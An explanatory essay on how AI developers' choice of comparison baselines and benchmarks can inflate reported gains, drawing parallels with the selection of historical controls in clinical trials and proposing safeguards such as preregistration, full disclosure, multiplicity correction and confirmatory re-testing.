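The Gemini 2.5 Pro report compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had reached a worrying level. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. This comparison is also flawed, because the experts took the virology test in the harder format and Gemini was given the easier one. The report does not show why Google left out the expert baseline.

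Reed and colleagues chose reports that were among the most detailed of their time, so other companies' reports may have been less complete. The three reports also can't show how reporting has changed since then, though Reed and colleagues had the impression that it had become more detailed over time.

None of these audits tracked how a developer's choice of older models, rivals and benchmarks changed from one release to the next, or asked researchers whether they had made such choices after seeing the scores. An auditor could test for selective choice of benchmarks by listing every benchmark in a developer's previous report and having an outside group run the new model on those the developer had dropped. If the new model consistently gained less on the dropped benchmarks than on those the developer kept, selection would be a likely explanation. The auditor would still have to rule out ordinary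 reasons for dropping a benchmark, especially that the older model had already scored close to the maximum, leaving little room for improvement.

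## Safeguards in clinical trials and in AI evaluation

Auditors can seldom tell from a published comparison alone whether researchers chose the baseline for its score, so most safeguards have to apply while researchers are choosing it. Chiam and colleagues make six recommendations for hybrid trials, based on their simulations, regulators' guidance and the practice of systematic reviews. Most have a counterpart in AI evaluation, and some are easier to follow there.

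### Choosing controls without looking at their results

To select historical trials, investigators should first write down which patients, endpoints and treatments have to match, which databases they will search and how far back they will go. Chiam and colleagues advise basing these criteria on information that existed before the historical trials had results, such as dated versions of their protocols. Investigators who already know the results can write a criterion that excludes a trial with inconvenient results.

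Assessors then decide whether each trial meets the criteria, which often takes clinical judgment. They should see the trial's design, dates, endpoint definition, average patient characteristics and amount of missing data. Where possible, they should not see how the control patients fared, even on a related endpoint. If they already know any of these results, they should record what they knew when they decided.

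An AI developer could choose its baseline by a rule such as "the latest released version at its default settings". A colleague who hasn't seen the scores could check that the prompts, tools, answer limits and test software match. Keeping the results hidden from the person checking is easier than in medicine, because a developer can store settings and scores in separate files, while a medical specialist may already remember the results of a well-known trial.

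A rule that ignores scores can still produce a misleading baseline. Chiam and colleagues note that choosing trials by region or period causes bias if control patients fared differently in that region or period. Similarly, a developer who always compares a new model with the version from two years earlier will report large gains. Those gains may be real, but they don't show how much the new model improved on the version just before it.

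Investigators who have data on individual patients can also match or weight the historical patients to resemble those in the new trial. This corrects for measured differences such as age or disease severity. It can't correct for choosing a historical trial by its results, because patients' characteristics don't explain a response rate that was low by chance.

The closest equivalent to matching patients in AI evaluation is to compare models question by question, using only questions that have not changed between versions of the benchmark. It works better than matching patients, since both models can answer exactly the same questions. But like matching, it doesn't correct for a run that scored low by chance.

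### Disclosing the candidate pool and fixing the final set

Chiam and colleagues recommend publishing the search strategy and every trial it found, including those the investigators rejected early, so that readers can see how much room there was for selection. Investigators should settle the final set before the new trial starts and give a reason for each exclusion. If the amount of borrowing depends on data from the new controls, they should fix the candidate trials and the decision rule in advance.

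Disclosure is harder to verify in AI evaluation than in clinical trials. Outsiders can search registries and journals for a missing trial, but a company's internal model runs may leave no public record. To make its disclosure verifiable, a company would have to keep complete logs and let an auditor see them. Access to logs also helped the AI auditor described earlier detect selection.

Regulators have focused on when sponsors choose external controls. E10, a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), accepts such controls "only in limited circumstances", typically when the expected effect is large and the natural course of the disease is well known. According to Chiam and colleagues, both E10 and a 2023 draft from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stress that sponsors must choose the source of external controls before any comparative analysis.

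FDA's *Considerations for the Design and Conduct of Externally Controlled Trials* (2023) is a draft of non-binding recommendations. Slides from the Reagan-Udall Foundation (2023) summarize its advice to choose the external control group before the trial starts, rather than after a single-arm trial (one with no control group of its own) has finished. BIO, an industry association, objected in its *Comments on Considerations for the Design and Conduct of Externally Controlled Trials* (2023) that the draft leaves out hybrid trials and data available only as group totals. FDA's separate draft on Bayesian methods does cover historical controls used to build priors, and Chiam and colleagues cite it in support of all six of their recommendations.

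In Britain, a 2025 draft from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) would require sponsors to specify the external comparison set in advance and lock it. The draft covers hybrid trials because it includes external data used as only part of a control group. It concerns data collected outside clinical studies, but its principles also apply to controls from past trials, according to a law firm's summary, Baker McKenzie's *External control arms based on real world data MHRA consultation opens* (2025). The MHRA has closed its consultation and reports that it is analyzing the responses.

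ICH's draft E20, on trials whose design can change partway through, emphasizes justifying any external data in advance. The European Medicines Agency's *Development of a reflection paper on the use of external controls* sets out the scope of a paper that the agency has yet to draft. In November 2026, Chiam and colleagues still described the FDA, MHRA and E20 documents as drafts and said that guidance specific to hybrid trials was limited.

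### When the old results are already public

Requiring investigators to choose historical controls before the new trial starts prevents them from choosing controls to suit the new results. But they may already know the historical controls' results when they choose. Such a deadline would not have prevented the selection that Chiam and colleagues simulated, because their hypothetical investigators would have met it.

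When historical results are public, investigators may be unable to prove that those results did not influence their choice of controls. They may also have used the results to set the new trial's size, endpoint or entry criteria, which determine which old trials look suitable. Chiam and colleagues accept that completely separating the choice of controls from knowledge of their results may be unrealistic, so they want investigators to document what they knew. AI developers have the same problem because they usually ran the old models themselves.

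Limiting the available choices can reduce the harm. In the simulations, most of the bias disappeared when investigators who excluded a trial also had to exclude every older one, but this rule reduced power.

A similar restriction would reduce the bias when an AI developer builds a baseline from eight equally good earlier runs. A developer who may average any subset can pick the lowest single run, which is on average $1.42s$ below the true score, where $s$ is the noise in one run. If the developer must instead average every run since a chosen starting point, the lowest available baseline is only about $0.5s$ below. When newer versions are really better, leaving out the old ones also raises the baseline.

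### Testing other selections and finding the tipping point

The sixth recommendation is to check how much the conclusion depends on which historical trials were selected. Investigators can leave out one trial at a time, include trials of uncertain eligibility or restrict the period the trials come from. They should also analyze the randomized patients alone. Conventional sensitivity analyses can't reveal this dependence because they vary the statistical method but keep the same historical trials.

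A tipping-point analysis measures how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. Zhu and colleagues describe a simple version for single-arm trials with external controls. The analyst subtracts a possible bias $\delta$ from the estimated effect, which shifts the whole confidence interval by the same amount. The tipping point is the smallest bias at which the interval includes zero.

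The same calculation can mislead when the historical trials are selected, as the secukinumab trial shows. With all eight historical trials, the interval ran from 9.0 to 56.1 percentage points, so a bias of 9.0 points would overturn the result. With the single trial chosen for power, the interval began at 22.3 points. Selection therefore made the result look more than twice as robust, even though it probably increased the bias.

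Chiam and colleagues suggest adding a hypothetical omitted trial to the pooled controls. Suppose 40 of 100 treated patients responded, compared with 50 of 200 pooled controls (25%), a significant difference in a one-sided test at the 2.5% level. An omitted trial with 50 control patients would remove the significance only if at least 23 of them (46%) had responded. That is more than three standard deviations above 25%, so one missing trial is unlikely to explain the difference. If two such trials were missing, a response rate of about 39% in each would remove the significance.

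### What AI reporting standards ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Reed and colleagues used this checklist to assess three safety reports. Under STREAM, a developer that compares a model with human experts should report how many experts took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the time and resources they had, and their scores with a measure of uncertainty. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and justify another point of comparison.

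For safety claims, a baseline can mislead because it is too high. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing models only with other models can cause "ratcheting", in which increasingly capable baselines make a worrying level of capability harder to notice. If each of ten releases scores 2 points higher than the last, no single report shows a large change, although the total rise is 20 points. Comparing each release with a fixed human baseline would reveal the total rise.

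STREAM also covers some of the choices that allow selection. A developer that used only part of a test should explain how it chose the questions. Developers should also say whether they set the score ranges that would indicate a dangerous capability before or after running the test, and whether they registered their interpretation publicly or with a credible third party. But none of the 28 criteria requires a list of the earlier models or runs that the developer considered as baselines. STREAM assesses only the quality of reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion with a poorly chosen baseline.

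Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and present a broader checklist in *Evaluation Cards*. Under it, evaluators should explain their choice of earlier models as baselines and how they made the comparison fair. Before the run, they should register the performance they expect relative to the baseline and the comparisons they will report. Afterwards, they should record any departures from the plan. They should also disclose whether they tested earlier versions without reporting them.

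For plans that contain confidential information, the checklist suggests publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone edits the file. The company can later reveal the plan and prove that it hasn't been altered. The hash doesn't show which old scores the company knew when it wrote the plan. A company could also register several plans and reveal only the most convenient one, so an auditor would need to know how many it registered.

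The public record falls well short of the checklist. Reuel and colleagues built an online tool that combines about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. The tool has a field for a link to a preregistration, which was filled in 0.0% of cases. It relies heavily on automatic collection and may have missed some preregistrations, so this doesn't prove that nobody had a plan.

Missing settings also make it hard for outsiders to re-run a published baseline. The limit on answer length was missing for 95.6% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and the sampling temperature (which controls randomness) was missing for 93.9%. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organizations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold. Some of those differences could be due to chance, since the threshold does not account for sampling noise.

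Reuel and colleagues' literature review included government documents, including the European Commission's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI and a UK AI Security Institute protocol for drawing out a model's full capabilities. They also cite a January 2026 draft from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, AI 800-2, as relevant work that appeared after their search.

### A protocol for eight earlier runs

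This invented case combines these measures. A developer trained its old model eight times with different random seeds and evaluated each version once. The developer knows from repeated evaluations that the noise in one score has a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The new model scores 63.0 in its first evaluation.

| Earlier run, oldest first | Score | New model's lead |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 61.0 | 2.0 |
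| 2 | 62.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 60.2 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 63.1 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 61.8 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 62.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 62.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 61.5 | 1.5 |

Before evaluating the new model, the developer should list all eight runs and write down a rule for choosing the baseline, such as using the latest run. The developer should also record that the old scores were already known. The developer then evaluates run 8 and the new model five times each, with the same questions, settings and test software. If run 8 averages 61.4 and the new model averages 63.2, the gain is 1.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from, say, 0.3 to 3.3. Publishing the table as well lets readers see how much the first result depended on the baseline.

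If the claim is about the old models in general, the developer should evaluate all eight again. Evaluating each one once takes eight evaluations, only three more than evaluating run 8 five times. It also lowers the lead needed for significance from 1.5 points to 1.3, because the baseline averages eight scores instead of five.

Now suppose the developer sees all the scores before choosing run 6. An ordinary one-sided test at the 2.5% level requires a lead of 3.3 points, so the 3.6-point lead passes, with a p-value of 1.7%. Dunnett's method for eight comparisons raises the required lead to 4.5 points and the p-value to about 9%, so the result is no longer significant.

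The developer could instead evaluate run 6 again. If the eight versions are equally good, its new scores should average about 61.5, and the 3.6-point lead would shrink by more than half. If the claim is only about run 6, the new result needs no correction for choosing that run after seeing the first scores.

A reader who saw only the 3.6-point lead could ask how many candidate baselines would make it non-significant. The answer is two, because a single undisclosed alternative would raise the corrected p-value to 3.1%, above the 2.5% limit.

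If a provider has retired an old model or a rival won't give access to it, a developer can't re-run it and has to rely on old scores. The developer should then use the average of all eight scores or correct for having chosen one of them. Neither remedy makes the comparison fair if the test software has changed since. The developer could at least rescore the old model's saved answers with the new scoring program, provided the questions are the same.

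### Room for exploration

A strict rule that fixes baselines in advance can be a poor fit for fast research. Developers may try dozens of ideas in a week without knowing beforehand which comparison will be informative. They may also discover that the planned baseline had a faulty prompt, in which case keeping it would exaggerate the gain. McCaslin and colleagues allow for such discoveries by letting evaluators change a registered interpretation if they acknowledge the change. Another objection is the paperwork. Reuel and colleagues note that manually completed forms duplicate work and that developers have not widely adopted them, which is partly why their tool collects information automatically.

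These objections are strongest for early experiments. A developer can explore freely, label the results as exploratory and then test the most promising version on fresh data against a fixed baseline. Suppose 20 new versions are all no better than the old model. If the developer tests each at the 2.5% level, an average of 0.5 will pass by chance. If those that pass must pass again on fresh data, with both models re-evaluated, the average falls to 0.0125, or about one false success in 80 such projects.

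The second test also rejects some real improvements. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting an improvement, the improvement will pass both only 64% of the time. The developer can avoid much of this loss by choosing the most promising version without a significance test and spending most of the evaluation budget on the confirmatory test.

Reserved questions can stop serving as fresh data if a developer keeps testing on them. REUSE addresses this problem by limiting what each test reveals. For long tasks, a proper confirmation may cost too much. The developer can still publish the exploratory gain, labeled as awaiting confirmation, much as Arena marks the scores of privately tested models as preliminary.
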